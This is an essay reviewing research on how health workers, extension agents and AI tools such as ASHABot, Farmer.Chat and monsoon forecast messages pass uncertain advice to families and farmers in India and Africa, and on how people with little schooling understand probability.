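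The midwives were also afraid to reveal gaps in their knowledge. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said. So most midwives who didn't know an answer ignored the question instead of saying so. An ASHA who got no reply could not tell whether the midwives didn't know the answer or were just busy.

In the meantime, if a question seemed urgent or important, ASHAs consulted a handbook, a midwife or a doctor. One had asked about giving an infant too much iron syrup, because babies move their hands and the dose is hard to control. When she got no answer, she asked a health officer, who said an extra drop or two would do no harm. ASHAs who already knew part of an answer used what they knew. One asked three times which hospitals gave free treatment under a government scheme, then sent people to the two she knew of. Ramjee and colleagues do not report whether she mentioned that there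 might be others.

The ASHAs liked that the chatbot replied "I don't know" when it couldn't answer, and this made its other answers more believable to them. At first they tested it on questions whose answers they knew, or checked its replies with midwives and handbooks, but they checked less as they found the replies to be correct. That is reasonable, but if "I don't know" marks the doubtful cases, workers may treat every other answer as certain. Two doctors had reviewed samples of the answers before the trial and scored their accuracy at 94% and 85%, so some of the answers that ASHAs received without any warning were probably wrong.

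The trial also complicates the finding from the mock-ups that the Health Department's official language made workers stop and think. ASHABot introduced itself as a partner of the state health ministry, and this gave workers a reason not to question it. ASHAs told the researchers that if it disagreed with their midwife they would lean towards the chatbot, because "whatever the government says is correct." The tone may explain the difference, since the department's chatbot in the mock-ups was stiff and ASHABot was friendly. Or the effect of official language may wear off with use, a possibility that Wadhwa and colleagues raise. A government logo is therefore not a dependable way to keep workers alert.

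Not everyone deferred to ASHABot. Its most active user believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food. When the chatbot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, which was correct according to Ramjee and colleagues, she asked her midwife. The midwife agreed with her, and they both kept to their view.

The researchers interviewed only ASHAs who had asked at least ten questions, so all of these accounts come from willing users. One woman sent almost a third of all the messages.

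### What the worker tells the family

Among these researchers, only Sehgal and colleagues recorded ASHAs giving advice. At the start of each session, someone from a partner charity handed the ASHA a phone and told her that a woman wanted guidance, but the caller was an actor with a script. For ten ASHAs, the caller played a mother who had a nine-month-old girl and was wary of Antara, a contraceptive injection that lasts three months. For the other ten, the caller played a mother of four daughters who was considering sterilisation while her family pressed her to try for a son. The ASHAs learned only afterwards that the call was part of a study, and could then have the recording deleted.

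The ASHAs gave advice from their own training and experience, without AI, so the calls are evidence of how they talked about uncertain matters when a caller pressed them, but not of what happens to a chatbot's caveats. ASHAs would have to explain an AI's answer in the same kind of conversation.

The woman considering sterilisation wanted to know how long she would have to rest, because somebody had to cook and mind the children. One ASHA told her 8 to 10 days and another told her two months. None of the ASHAs said her figure was uncertain, explained what recovery depends on or suggested asking a clinician. One first said the operation caused no difficulty, then conceded that a woman has to rest, and then said that up to a month would be fine. When the caller objected that she could not leave the housework for a month, the ASHA told her that her eldest daughter and in-laws would help, without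 asking whether they could.

A listener who hears one confident figure cannot tell that the ASHA in the next village would have given a very different one. The workers' disagreement was the best available evidence of how uncertain the answer was, but only the researchers, who had listened to all the calls, knew of it.

Some ASHAs acknowledged that the Antara injection can change a woman's periods, and discussed what to do about it. Others denied it. When the caller mentioned reports that periods might stop or become very heavy, one ASHA told her, "No, nothing like that will happen." These changes are a well-known side effect. A woman who accepts the injection because of that denial and then stops having periods will have good reason to distrust the next thing the ASHA tells her.

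The most puzzling case is a health worker with 21 years of experience. A caller asked her twice whether it could be harmful to become pregnant again with a nine-month-old at home. "No, no, there is no harm," she replied. In an interview soon afterwards, she correctly described the risks of a pregnancy so soon after a birth. She knew the risks but didn't tell the caller, much as people retelling economic forecasts left out how reliable a forecast was even though they could say. But she was answering a direct question, so the lack of a prompt can't be the whole explanation. She may have wanted to reassure the woman or end the call, or she may have misheard. Sehgal and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the pressure of a live conversation, a plausible explanation that rests on a single case.

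When a caller asked about a contraceptive pill, one ASHA replied, "I do not have much information about it," and went back to recommending condoms. Her answer was honest, but the caller still did not know whether the pill would suit her. The ASHA could have offered to find out, and a chatbot that answers clinical questions might help in such cases.

The calls were unexpected, which probably made them worse than ordinary counselling. The ASHAs did not know the caller and had no time to prepare, and several seemed to think the government was assessing them. In interviews they described working more slowly, returning to a household over several days, speaking to the woman alone and consulting a midwife, so a doubt they leave out of one conversation may come up in the next. Two scripts, one actor and 20 women in one district are too few to show how often ASHAs in general leave doubt out.

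Sehgal and colleagues also let the ASHAs try a practice chatbot that played a hesitant village woman, so that they could rehearse talking to her. It was not built to give advice, and nobody had checked its lines for medical accuracy. Yet two ASHAs wanted to play its voice to reluctant relatives, and one explained that the recording "will make them listen, make them understand." This suggestion shows how easily families could come to treat AI speech as authoritative, even when its designers never meant it as advice. Two other workers wanted to ask the chatbot clinical questions.

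The ASHABot trial includes a full account of advice being passed on, again about the Antara injection. Two women had heard that Antara disturbs the menstrual cycle and feared that it would make them permanently infertile. Their ASHA asked the chatbot, which replied that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and that the injection did not cause infertility. That evening she explained this to the women and showed them the answer on her phone. Both came for the injection the next morning.

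Here the ASHA told the two women about the side effect rather than denying it, and explained why it need not frighten them. Ramjee and colleagues present this as a success, and it may well have been one. But the account is the ASHA's own, and nobody asked the women what they had understood. Sehgal and colleagues argue that agreeing to a contraceptive does not prove that the counselling was good, because a woman who understands her options may also decide to wait or refuse. By that standard, success depends on whether the two women would have recognised an irregular period as the side effect they had heard about.

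### Reasons to sound sure

The problems in the calls seem to reflect the workers' circumstances more than individual failings, and many people in their position would probably talk the same way.

An ASHA's influence depends on whether people believe her. In the pneumonia study, 19 of the 21 workers thought patients would trust them over the app, and one recalled that families used to ignore ASHAs. This trust took years to build, and an app that contradicted the worker could damage it. "They'll think that I am telling different things at different times," one said. Three of the 21 would not tell patients if the app failed or disagreed with the worker. The worker quoted above planned to say she suddenly felt ill and would come back later.

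Some health workers hold back details out of kindness. A worker who tried the jaundice app warned that "explaining too much would cause the villagers to worry or panic." Panic can lead a family to spend borrowed money on a needless trip to the hospital, though too little worry can do more harm.

Training may also discourage health workers from passing on caveats. India's national training manual for ASHAs covers listening, exploring concerns and negotiation, but two of the workers Sehgal and colleagues interviewed mainly remembered that they should explain again if a family did not agree. A third, who had visited one household four or five times, said, "We are tired of explaining, they just don't understand." A worker who expects to repeat a message until the family accepts it has little use for a caveat, which gives the family another reason to hesitate. The researchers do not blame the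 training, because they could not observe what each woman had learned or how her supervisors had taught it.

Supervisors can also discourage health workers from admitting uncertainty. One ASHA told Wadhwa and colleagues that she once typed 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100 and asked her supervisor how to correct it. He scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. Several ASHABot users valued the chatbot because they could ask it simple questions without a midwife or doctor judging them. Workers who have learned to hide doubt from their superiors may be uncomfortable showing it to families.

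ASHAs can also have a financial reason to reassure clients. The government pays them for completed tasks, and payments often arrive late or irregularly. For sterilisation, it pays an ASHA per case for counselling the client, motivating her and following up. An ASHA who tells a woman that recovery might take two months may counsel her well but earn nothing if the woman decides to wait. None of these studies compared workers who were paid in different ways, so they can't show that the payment makes anyone sound more certain.

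Finally, doubt takes time to explain, and ASHAs already have household visits to make and reports to enter on their phones. When invited to ask questions at the end of their interviews, several talked about workload and pay instead of the study. If an ASHA tells a woman "it depends on how you heal", the woman is likely to ask a further question, and the ASHA may then need to call a midwife who may not pick up. One ASHA promised to make the bread for a woman who was worried about housework after the operation. That addressed the woman's uncertainty better than any estimate in the calls did, but the ASHA would have had to do it in her own time.

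## What happens to advice and forecasts between adviser and farmer?

An ASHA usually talks to the family herself, but farm advice may pass through several people before anyone acts on it. In *Limited Attention and Information Loss in the Lab-to-Farm Knowledge Chain*, Niu and Ragasa (2017) tested people at each step of such a chain in Malawi. They asked extension agents, lead farmers and other farmers the same six questions about pit planting, a way of growing crops in small pits that can raise yields and help farmers cope with extreme weather. The method takes labour but little cash, so a farmer who does it badly is more likely to lack the details than the money.

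### Six questions about a pit

The table shows the answers that agronomists accepted, and how many farmers gave them among the 1,243 who had heard of pit planting.

| Question | Accepted answer | Farmers who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| How wide is the pit? | 15 to 50 cm | 84% |
| How deep is it? | 5 to 15 cm | 22% |
| How far apart are the pits? | 50 to 100 cm | 38% |
| Does fertiliser go in? | Yes | 85% |
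| What kind? | Organic | 94% |
| How are the pits laid out? | In straight rows or along the contours | 80% |

To trace how advice changed from person to person, Niu and Ragasa matched agents, lead farmers and other farmers by the areas where they worked or lived. On average, agents answered 4.35 of the six questions correctly, and lead farmers in their areas answered 3.79. In a second set of matches, between lead farmers and other farmers, the averages were 3.79 and 3.69, a difference that could be due to chance.

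The 2017 paper concludes that most of the loss happens between agents and lead farmers, but it leaves out what the agents themselves didn't know. Ordinary farmers averaged 2.31 fewer correct answers than the researchers behind the advice would have given, assuming the researchers would get all six right. About 70% of that loss came before the agents taught anyone, and about a quarter came between agents and lead farmers. The journal version of the study, which Niu and Ragasa published in 2018, does count the loss between researchers and agents. No agent answered all six questions correctly, though some farmers did. Yet agents had rated the method's difficulty at only 2.5 out of 10.

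An AI model could help most with this first gap, since an agent who can look up the right depth doesn't need to remember it. The lead farmer would still have to remember what the agent said.

Matching people by area does not prove who taught whom. In a conference paper on the same study, Ragasa cites national surveys in which only 1 to 3% of households reported getting advice from a lead farmer. Even the 13% mentioned earlier would mean that most farmers learned about the pits from someone else. The similar scores of lead farmers and their neighbours may therefore show that little teaching took place, rather than that lead farmers passed the advice on well.

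In the fully matched chain, 19 of the 253 ordinary farmers had heard about pit planting directly from an agent. According to the paper's text, they scored higher than the rest, which would make their average 4.53 and the others' 3.62. The labels in the paper's table are the other way round, but the wider margin of error beside 4.53 fits the smaller group. Hearing the advice directly may have helped these farmers, or agents may have chosen to visit keener ones.

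The test measured loss of detail but not loss of uncertainty. If a farmer hears "5 to 15 centimetres" and tells a neighbour "exactly 10", the advice now sounds more exact than it was, but the neighbour still gets full marks for answering "10". The scores also leave out the roughly three-quarters of Malawian farmers who had never heard of pit planting.

### Details that farmers do not notice

Niu and Ragasa explain the missing details with a model of limited attention, which they take from the economists Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein. A technique has several details, and each farmer starts with a belief about which of them matter. Paying attention to a detail takes effort, so the farmer attends only to those that seem worth it. In the model, she tries to maximise

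net payoff = yield − cost of attention

Suppose a farmer believes that how deep she digs makes no difference to her harvest. She digs to whatever depth is easiest and never compares her harvests by depth, so she never discovers that she is wrong. More seasons of farming do not help, because she isn't looking at the evidence they produce. A summary that points out the detail she neglected can help.

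The same could happen to caveats. An agent who decides that the cautious sentences in a chatbot's answer are a formality may stop reading them and miss one that matters. This is an extension of the model, which Niu and Ragasa apply only to farming techniques.

They also try to separate failures of teaching from failures of learning. They reason that if farmers who received an agent's advice know more overall, the teaching works. If those farmers improve on only one or two details, they are probably attending to only part of the lesson. If advice makes no difference to the overall score, the teacher may be at fault.

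Farmers who had received advice from an agent answered 0.39 more questions correctly than those who hadn't, or 0.23 more after adjusting for factors such as wealth, schooling and other sources of information. The only clear gain was in one detail, the distance between pits. Niu and Ragasa interpret this as a sign of limited attention. Among lead farmers, advice from agents did not raise the overall score, and they interpret this as a failure of teaching.

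These regressions cannot really distinguish between the two. If agents talked mainly about spacing, even farmers who listened perfectly would improve only on spacing. Niu and Ragasa acknowledge that poor teaching could also produce this pattern, and Ragasa notes that most of the results are correlations.

The remedy they propose makes sense under either explanation. Agents would hand out a one-page summary of the important details or, in Ragasa's version, show a short video with a checklist. This resembles the on-screen reminder that led people to pass on how reliable economic forecasts were, except that both the agent and the farmer would see it.

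Someone would first have to decide which details to emphasise. Ragasa says farmers most often ignore the width and layout of the pits, but in the 2017 figures most farmers got those right and made mistakes with depth and spacing. Paper may also be the wrong medium, since only 3% of the farmers who knew of pit planting used printed material on agriculture.

### Training one farmer to teach the rest

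Field experiments in Mozambique by Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu (2017) raise similar doubts about lead farmers. According to Niu and Ragasa's summary, trained lead farmers used the techniques more, but their knowledge did not increase significantly. Training the agents and lead farmers also did not lead other farmers to adopt the techniques. The lead farmers may have learned to do things they could not explain, or the knowledge test may have missed what they had learned.

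Other evidence is more encouraging. In a randomised trial by Beaman and colleagues, which Niu and Ragasa also describe, farmers learned and adopted more where several people in the community knew a technique than where only one lead farmer was trained. Having several informants could also help farmers recognise uncertainty, because a farmer who asks two people can notice when they disagree. Fisher, Holden and Katengeza linked 180 lead farmers in Malawi to 455 followers and found that motivated lead farmers tended to have followers who knew and used more, though this may be because keen farmers live near each other.

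### Sending the odds to 38 million farmers

A farmer can dig a good pit without knowing how strong the evidence for pits is, but the uncertainty in a forecast is a large part of what she needs to know. If she sows after the first rains and a long dry spell follows, the crop may fail, so she has to judge how likely the rains are to last.

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages forecasting when the monsoon would reach their area. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting system, which estimated the chance that the rainy season would start in each of the next four weeks, or later. A wet spell counted as the start only if no ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days.

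Their argument for sending probabilities is that the right decision depends on facts the forecaster cannot see. Suppose that planting now instead of waiting gains a farmer G if the rains last and costs her L if they stop, and that q is the chance that they stop. Planting now pays on average if

q < G / (G + L)

In an invented example, two neighbours would each gain four bags of grain by planting now if the rains last. One has a job in town and would lose the equivalent of six bags if the crop failed, so he should plant only if the chance that the rains stop is below 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%. The other lives off her field, and a failed crop would leave her with debts worth 16 bags, so her limit is 4 / (4 + 16), or 20%. If the chance is 30%, he should plant and she should wait. If an adviser tells them both only to wait, he misses out on four bags if the rains last. If the adviser tells them both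 only to plant, she takes a 30% chance of debts worth 16 bags.

Aitken and colleagues prove more generally that, if forecasts are well calibrated, no farmer does worse on average with the probabilities than with a flat prediction made from them. They assume that the probabilities reach the farmer and that she understands them. She loses the advantage if an intermediary turns "30%" into "the rains won't last". But an extension agent who knows both neighbours could use the 30% to advise each of them differently, which no ministry could do for 38 million people.

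Some farmers adopt a forecast's probabilities as their own without weighing them against anything else. To protect these farmers, a forecast has to include what they already know. By late June, a farmer knows perfectly well whether the rains have started in her area, but a forecast based only on past dates ignores this. In one area of India, past dates alone gave a 9% chance that the season would start in the week after 26 June. If the rains had not started by then, the right figure was much higher:

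P(starts next week, given no start yet) = P(starts that week) / P(no start by 26 June)

The researchers' statistical model put the probability at 42%. Together with the 9% figure, this implies that the season starts after 26 June in only about one year in five (0.09 / 0.42 ≈ 0.21). A farmer would have done better to rely on her own observations than to trust the 9%.

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, found that the AI weather models were generally overconfident. The season started less often than the predicted probabilities implied, so the forecasts overstated certainty before anyone retold them. Beyond one week ahead, the models also did not reliably improve on what a farmer could work out from past dates and the absence of rain. The team therefore blended two of them, Google's NeuralGCM and a European model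 called AIFS, with the statistical model. The blend was well calibrated in tests on past seasons and improved on the statistical model alone at up to four weeks ahead, though by less at longer range.

The 2025 season was a hard test for the forecasts because the monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, but some messages went out too late. In seven of the forecast areas, which were squares roughly 200 kilometres across, the season had already begun by the researchers' definition before the first message was sent. In five more, farmers received a single forecast one to three days too late. The accuracy figures exclude these messages, but farmers who received a forecast after the rains had begun had reason to doubt the next one.

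### What farmers made of the forecasts

The wording of a message determines whether the farmer who reads it still gets a calibrated probability. Precision Development (PxD, 2025), which sends farm advice to mobile phones, led the design of the messages and tested several rounds of wording with farmers. Aitken and colleagues likewise used focus groups to make the probabilities easier to understand, which can be a problem even when nobody retells the message.

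An earlier pilot in 2024 used a simpler format. Its onset forecasts went out about 40 days ahead and gave a nine-day range for the likely start, according to PxD's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. A range expresses uncertainty without a percentage, but someone retelling it can still turn "between the 10th and the 18th" into "around the 14th". In phone surveys, 90% of farmers said the information was useful for planting decisions, but this does not show that they understood it. Ragasa warns that farmers in almost every setting rate extension services very highly, perhaps partly out of politeness.

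The pilot could also measure how far forecasts spread by word of mouth. PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024* explains that the onset forecast went to 30% of farmers in some sub-districts of Telangana and to 90% in others, chosen at random. If farmers who received no message know more about the forecast in the 90% areas than in the 30% areas, they probably heard it from neighbours. Comparing their version with the original text would then directly test, on a very large scale, how the forecast changes as people pass it on. The registry entry lists learning from peers as a research question but gives no results.

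*AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (Asia Insurance Post, 2025) reports that between 31% and 52% of farmers in phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar adjusted their planting decisions in 2025, mainly how they prepared the land and when they sowed. Government call centres conducted the surveys. Farmers adjust their plans every year as the rains approach, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have made these changes without the forecasts.

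Aitken and colleagues argue that a changed decision is still the right thing to measure, provided there is such a comparison. A single season's harvest is weak evidence of whether a forecast was worth having. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of flood and no flood comes, the farmers who took precautions look worse off than those who did nothing, although doing so was sensible. A cautious farmer may even earn less on average because of good forecasts, for instance by buying drought-tolerant seed that yields less in normal years.

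Their argument holds only if farmers understand the forecast correctly. A farmer who reads "60% chance that the rains start in week three" and one who hears from a cousin that "the rains start in week three" may both move their sowing date. If success is measured by changed decisions, both count as successes, though the second farmer does not know that she needs a plan in case the rains are late. This measure therefore cannot show whether farmers learned that the forecast was uncertain.

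A trial in the eastern state of Odisha also measures understanding. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes 57 randomly chosen blocks (administrative areas) where farmers received recorded voice calls and text messages, and 61 where they received only texts. Interviewers surveyed about 1,000 farmers in each group. The outcomes registered in Harigaya (2025), *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, include whether farmers understood the probabilities and whether they shared the messages with others. Neither entry gives results. The trial can show whether adding voice calls helps people who struggle to read, but it can't measure the effect of the forecast itself because both groups received it by text.

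Even when a forecast is texted directly to farmers, other people often hear it secondhand. The 2025 messages went to farmers registered with government schemes, the largest of which supports people who own land. Tenants and relatives who share the work probably heard the forecast from someone else, if at all. The Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025), the University of Chicago group behind the model, says that word of mouth is one of the usual ways Indian farmers learn when to expect the rains.

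### When a good forecast is wrong

The ministry's programme built on a randomised study in Telangana by Burlig, Jina and colleagues. Farmers who received a forecast of the monsoon's start a month ahead adjusted what they invested in planting, which brought substantial savings and avoided losses, according to a summary by the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative. The research network J-PAL reports that fewer than 10% of these farmers said they got information from the government or extension services.

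J-PAL reports that the forecast had been right in each of the past ten years, and about 73% of the time in tests on the past fifty years. An agent who wanted farmers to listen would be tempted to repeat only the ten-year record, and farmers who heard only that would expect the forecast to be right again the next year. Yet if the true rate is 73%, the chance of ten correct years in a row is only about 4% (0.73¹⁰), so either the forecast has become more accurate or the run was partly luck.

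If the forecast is right 73% of the time and each year is independent, the chance of at least one wrong forecast in three seasons is about 61% (1 − 0.73³), so most villages would soon see a failure. The Malawian specialist quoted earlier may be too pessimistic in thinking that many farmers would give up on AI after one failure, but a farmer who has been told the odds at least has a reason to keep listening.

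A correct forecast can also mislead farmers, because one correct forecast is as weak a reason to trust the service as one wrong forecast is to give up on it. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh whom PxD quotes, switched to more lucrative crops after the 2025 forecast and was pleased with the result. "I have increased trust in the forecast," he says, and he plans to rely on scientists' information in future.

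In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own model, which combines AI with conventional weather models. It gives probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, with an error of around four days, according to the minister responsible, quoted in Outlook Business. The monsoon then arrived late and weak, and June rainfall was nearly 38% below normal, according to *Kharif 2026* (2026), an account of the season by the farm software company Cropin. An evaluation of the 2026 messages would show how farmers respond to forecasts in a bad year.

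The new forecasts also create more chances for rewording. Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reports that they reach farmers through the ministry's data links and a digital farming platform. Whoever builds a service on that data may have to choose words for the probability, and an agent may then choose different ones. Farmers also had to keep the new forecasts separate from the department's seasonal forecast, which projected a below-normal monsoon across most of the country. The department said the new models were unrelated to that forecast. "Less rain this year" and "rain next week" can both be right, but someone retelling them in a hurry could easily merge them.

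### What chatbots give the adviser

Forecasters deliberately included probabilities in their messages, whereas developers of farming chatbots have mostly worked on making answers more specific. Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the charity Digital Green, has answered more than 1.5 million questions in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. It looks up its answers in agricultural extension documents. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* tests another approach, in which a model learns the facts during training.

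Experts first corrected thousands of answers to farmers' questions. A language model then broke the corrected answers into single facts, such as a dose of urea and the day to apply it. The developers instructed this model to leave out opinions and disclaimers, including "Please consult an expert". They also instructed it to score its confidence in each fact, giving 0.9 or more to established science and 0.5 to 0.6 to traditional practices with mixed evidence. They then trained a model to return the relevant facts, preferring "precise values rather than hedged ranges". Finally, another model turned the facts into a friendly reply and added safety precautions.

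Advice can be precise without overstating certainty. A farmer has to apply a definite amount of urea, so an agent can do little with "apply fertiliser appropriately". But a precise dose is useless if the diagnosis behind it is wrong, and a friendly reply full of exact figures gives the agent little reason to question the diagnosis.

The test results show where it would have been useful for answers to express some doubt. Training one small model this way raised the share of the experts' facts that it included from 26% to 50%, but the share of its own statements that matched the experts' list fell from 64% to 53%. Many of the unmatched statements may be true, but an agent reading the answer cannot tell which. On a score that combines the two measures, answers about irrigation averaged 61%, while answers about when to harvest vegetables averaged 23%. The tests checked facts, contradictions and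 tone, but not whether the model sounded less sure about harvesting vegetables than about irrigation. The paper says that responsible use requires a way to flag uncertain answers and pass them to an expert.

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Ghana in which a farmer reports a pest through an app and a language model drafts advice. A local extension officer approves or changes every new draft before the farmer sees it. As an intermediary, the officer edits the model's text instead of retelling it from memory.

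Of 135 drafts from training sessions, officers accepted 116 without changing their substance and corrected 19. Sixteen of the corrections concerned the choice or dose of pesticide, such as adding a local brand name or the exact amount for a knapsack sprayer. In nine cases, officers added or strengthened safety warnings, such as to wear protective clothing or keep chemicals away from water. Intermediaries can therefore add caveats as well as lose them, at least when they are given the text to check. The analysis did not cover whether officers kept, added or removed words like "probably".

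Li and colleagues treat the officers' approval as a reliable sign that the advice was correct. That approval may be less reliable than they assume, because the ASHAs accepted nearly every wrong answer that came with a colleague's story. Extension officers have formal training in agriculture, though, and may be harder to mislead about pests.

To save time, the system also reuses approved answers for later reports that are similar enough and involve the same pest, crop and growth stage. In a simulation of 1,240 reports, it reused an answer for about 60%. The system records whether an officer changed a draft, and by how much, but not how sure the officer was. If an officer approves an answer while half suspecting a different pest, the next farmer who sends a similar report will receive the same answer with no sign of that suspicion.

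## What can a listener with little schooling take from a statement of uncertainty?

In experiments, adults who never went to school judge simple chances well when they can see the possibilities in front of them. They have more trouble when the same chances are given only in words or figures, but so do many people with years of education. These results suggest that health workers who leave out a model's uncertainty because they think villagers cannot understand chance are underestimating them.

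### Betting on coloured chips

Fontanari, Girotto and colleagues tested Kaqchikel and K'iche' Maya adults who lived in remote Guatemalan villages and had no formal education. Medical Xpress' *Humans could have an innate sense of probability, research shows* (2014) describes the tasks. In the simplest, the experimenter showed four chips, three of one colour and one of another, and the villager bet on which colour the experimenter would draw. In others, villagers chose which of two sets of chips was more likely to contain a winning chip, or bet on whether two chips drawn at random would match. The villagers did as well as Maya schoolchildren aged seven to nine and as Italian adults.

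One kind of task resembles what a caveat asks of a listener. In the version that Girotto and Pighin (2015), in *Basic understanding of posterior probability*, describe, a box holds five red chips, four round and one square, and three green chips, all square. Before the draw, red is the better bet, at 5 chances in 8. The experimenter then takes out a chip, keeps it hidden and announces that it feels square. Only four chips are square, and just one of those is red:

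P(red | square) = 1 / 4

Green is now the better bet, and the Maya adults revised their bets correctly in tasks like this. A mother has to make the same kind of switch when she hears that a fever is probably harmless but dangerous if the child stops drinking. The experiment suggests that she can, but the Maya adults could see all the chips, whereas she has to rely on the worker to tell her how many children fall into each group.

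The villagers also never had to state a number. Someone can see that red is more likely than green without being able to say "five in eight". According to Physics Today's *Probabilistic reasoning is not dependent on education* (2014), Girotto himself warned against generalising too far because the tests did not cover more advanced reasoning.

The task with two sets of chips had another weakness, because a villager could have won by choosing the set with fewer losing chips, without comparing proportions. Alonso-Díaz, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2019), in *Intrinsic whole number bias in an indigenous population*, ruled out this strategy in a study of the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian rainforest. Participants saw two cards with red and black dots and chose the one that gave the better chance of red. When the better card had fewer red dots than the other, 94% of choices were still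 correct. On extra cards with equal numbers of black dots, where that strategy could not work, 83% of choices were correct, though only 24 people saw these cards. The participants had four years of schooling on average, so they had more contact with formal education than the Maya villagers.

How the researchers explained the task made a large difference. The first 86 people got only spoken instructions in their own language, and their choices were hard to interpret. The researchers then added practice cards with feedback, which 76 of the next 78 people completed successfully, and the results above come from those 76. The spoken instructions may have failed because of the translation or because the task was so odd, and Alonso-Díaz and colleagues could not tell which. A sentence that is clear to an intermediary may also need a demonstration before her listener understands it, which is a problem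 if she has only speech to work with.

### Ten beans on a plate

Economists who survey farmers and families in poor countries ask how likely they think a drought or an illness is, and often have them answer with beans or stones. Delavande, Giné and McKenzie (2011) reviewed this research in *Measuring subjective expectations in developing countries* and concluded that people can generally understand and answer such questions, and that the answers help to predict what they later do.

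The largest test of the method covered here took place in rural Malawi, where a fifth of the 3,172 adults had never been to school. *Subjective expectations in the context of HIV/AIDS in Malawi* (Delavande and Kohler, 2009) describes how interviewers gave each person ten beans and read out an explanation. No beans on the plate meant the event would certainly not happen, five meant it was as likely as not, and ten meant it was certain. The interviewers used bawo, a local board game, as an example, where seven beans meant the person expected to win seven games out of ten in the long run.

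To check understanding, researchers asked people how likely they were to go to market within two days, and then within two weeks. Anyone who goes within two days also goes within two weeks, so the second answer should never be lower. Only 19 of 3,221 people (0.6%) gave a lower second answer, and only about 6% avoided this by giving the same answer twice.

Delavande, Lee and Menon (2017), in *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, asked the same question in India and got a much weaker result. Their respondents were 45 or older, and nearly half had no schooling. At first, 21% broke the rule. After the interviewer explained the mistake, 20 of the 447 (about 4%) still did. Interviewers in Malawi left the beans from the first answer on the plate, and they too were told to explain any mistake and let the person answer again. If the published 0.6% counts the corrected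 answers, the fairer comparison is with India's 4%.

Lack of schooling explains little of the Indian result. Of those who broke the rule, 54% had never been to school, compared with 46% of the people with complete background records. About 23% of older Americans make the same kind of mistake when a national survey asks about their chances of survival.

The Indian respondents had more trouble with the rule that the chances of winning and losing must add up to the whole. Interviewers asked how likely they were to win a game of Ludo and how likely they were to lose it. The two answers should have added up to ten beans, but only 35% of the 423 people who answered managed this. A mother who hears that one child in ten has something serious may therefore not work out that nine don't, so a health worker can tell her both numbers.

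It may also matter which of the two possible outcomes a statement mentions first. Half of the Indian respondents used beans to show the chance of being alive in ten years, and the other half used them to show the chance of being dead. After the researchers converted all the answers into chances of survival, the group asked about being alive gave a chance 11 percentage points higher than the other group.

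All of these surveys measured how people expressed their own beliefs. Someone who can show her expectations with beans could plausibly understand an estimate that another person shows the same way, but that is a different skill. Even someone who did both perfectly could hold a mistaken belief. The Malawian respondents, for example, put their own risk of dying within a year at 20% on average, far above what mortality statistics implied.

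### When the listener has to do the sums

People's intuition about chance usually fails once they must combine several figures. Girotto and Pighin give the example of a prenatal test for an anomaly that affects 4% of pregnancies. The test is positive for 75% of affected pregnancies and for 12.5% of the others. Out of 100 women, about 3 have a positive result and an affected child (4 × 0.75), and 12 have a positive result and an unaffected child (96 × 0.125). A woman with a positive result therefore has this chance of an affected child:

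3 / (3 + 12) = 20%

Very few people get this right from the percentages, even among health professionals. About half of educated respondents get it right when the problem uses counts, such as "three out of the four women". But in studies of pregnant women, many of whom had a high school education or less, almost all failed even with counts, although the test mattered to them personally.

An intermediary should therefore never have to pass on the separate figures used in such a calculation. A model can do the arithmetic and give her one statement, such as "of 15 women with this result, 3 have an affected child", which she can show with 15 beans.

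Psychologists' pessimism about people's grasp of chance also comes partly from their methods. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in *The power of learning from experience*, points out that most studies since the 1970s have used written problems, whereas earlier ones let participants experience the frequencies. But Girotto and Pighin note that educated adults also make errors when they have to learn how a symptom relates to a disease from a series of patient records. A health worker who relies on her memory of past fever cases is in much the same position.

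### Numbers, pictures and stories

The usual advice for explaining risk to patients who can read is to use counts rather than percentages. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a paper on explaining the risk of broken bones, recommends the form "X out of 100 people like you". It also recommends icon arrays, which are rows of small figures with some coloured in, and cites evidence that they help even people with very low numeracy.

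Other studies give less support for using pictures. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* finds little evidence that icon arrays work better than other graphs for people who struggle with numbers or diagrams. It cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for those with low incomes, understood bar graphs better than icon arrays. Patients with severe lung disease who tried the decision aid *InformedTogether* had difficulty reading its icon array, possibly because it was poorly labelled or because they weren't used to diagrams. The review *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* explains that graph literacy, the ability to take information from a diagram, varies a good deal, and that people with less of it benefit less from visual aids.

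Large online trials don't establish which formats people who cannot read would understand. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* randomly assigned 858 people in Britain to see risks as words, bar charts, pie charts, or rows of 10 or 100 figures or circles. Participants understood all of the formats, but 70% of them had answered all four questions on a numeracy test correctly. A picture can be as hard to understand as a sentence for someone who has never learned its conventions. In Uttar Pradesh, health workers thought the larger and smaller pictures in the jaundice app showed children of different ages.

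Counts can also mislead. When two cards offered the same chance, Tsimane' participants who otherwise chose by proportion picked the card with more red dots 72% of the time. Americans do much the same. "10 in 100" may therefore sound more alarming than "1 in 10", and a listener may think "1 in 20" is a bigger risk than "1 in 10" because 20 is the larger number. A worker who compares two risks should use the same total for both, for example one child in twenty and two children in twenty.

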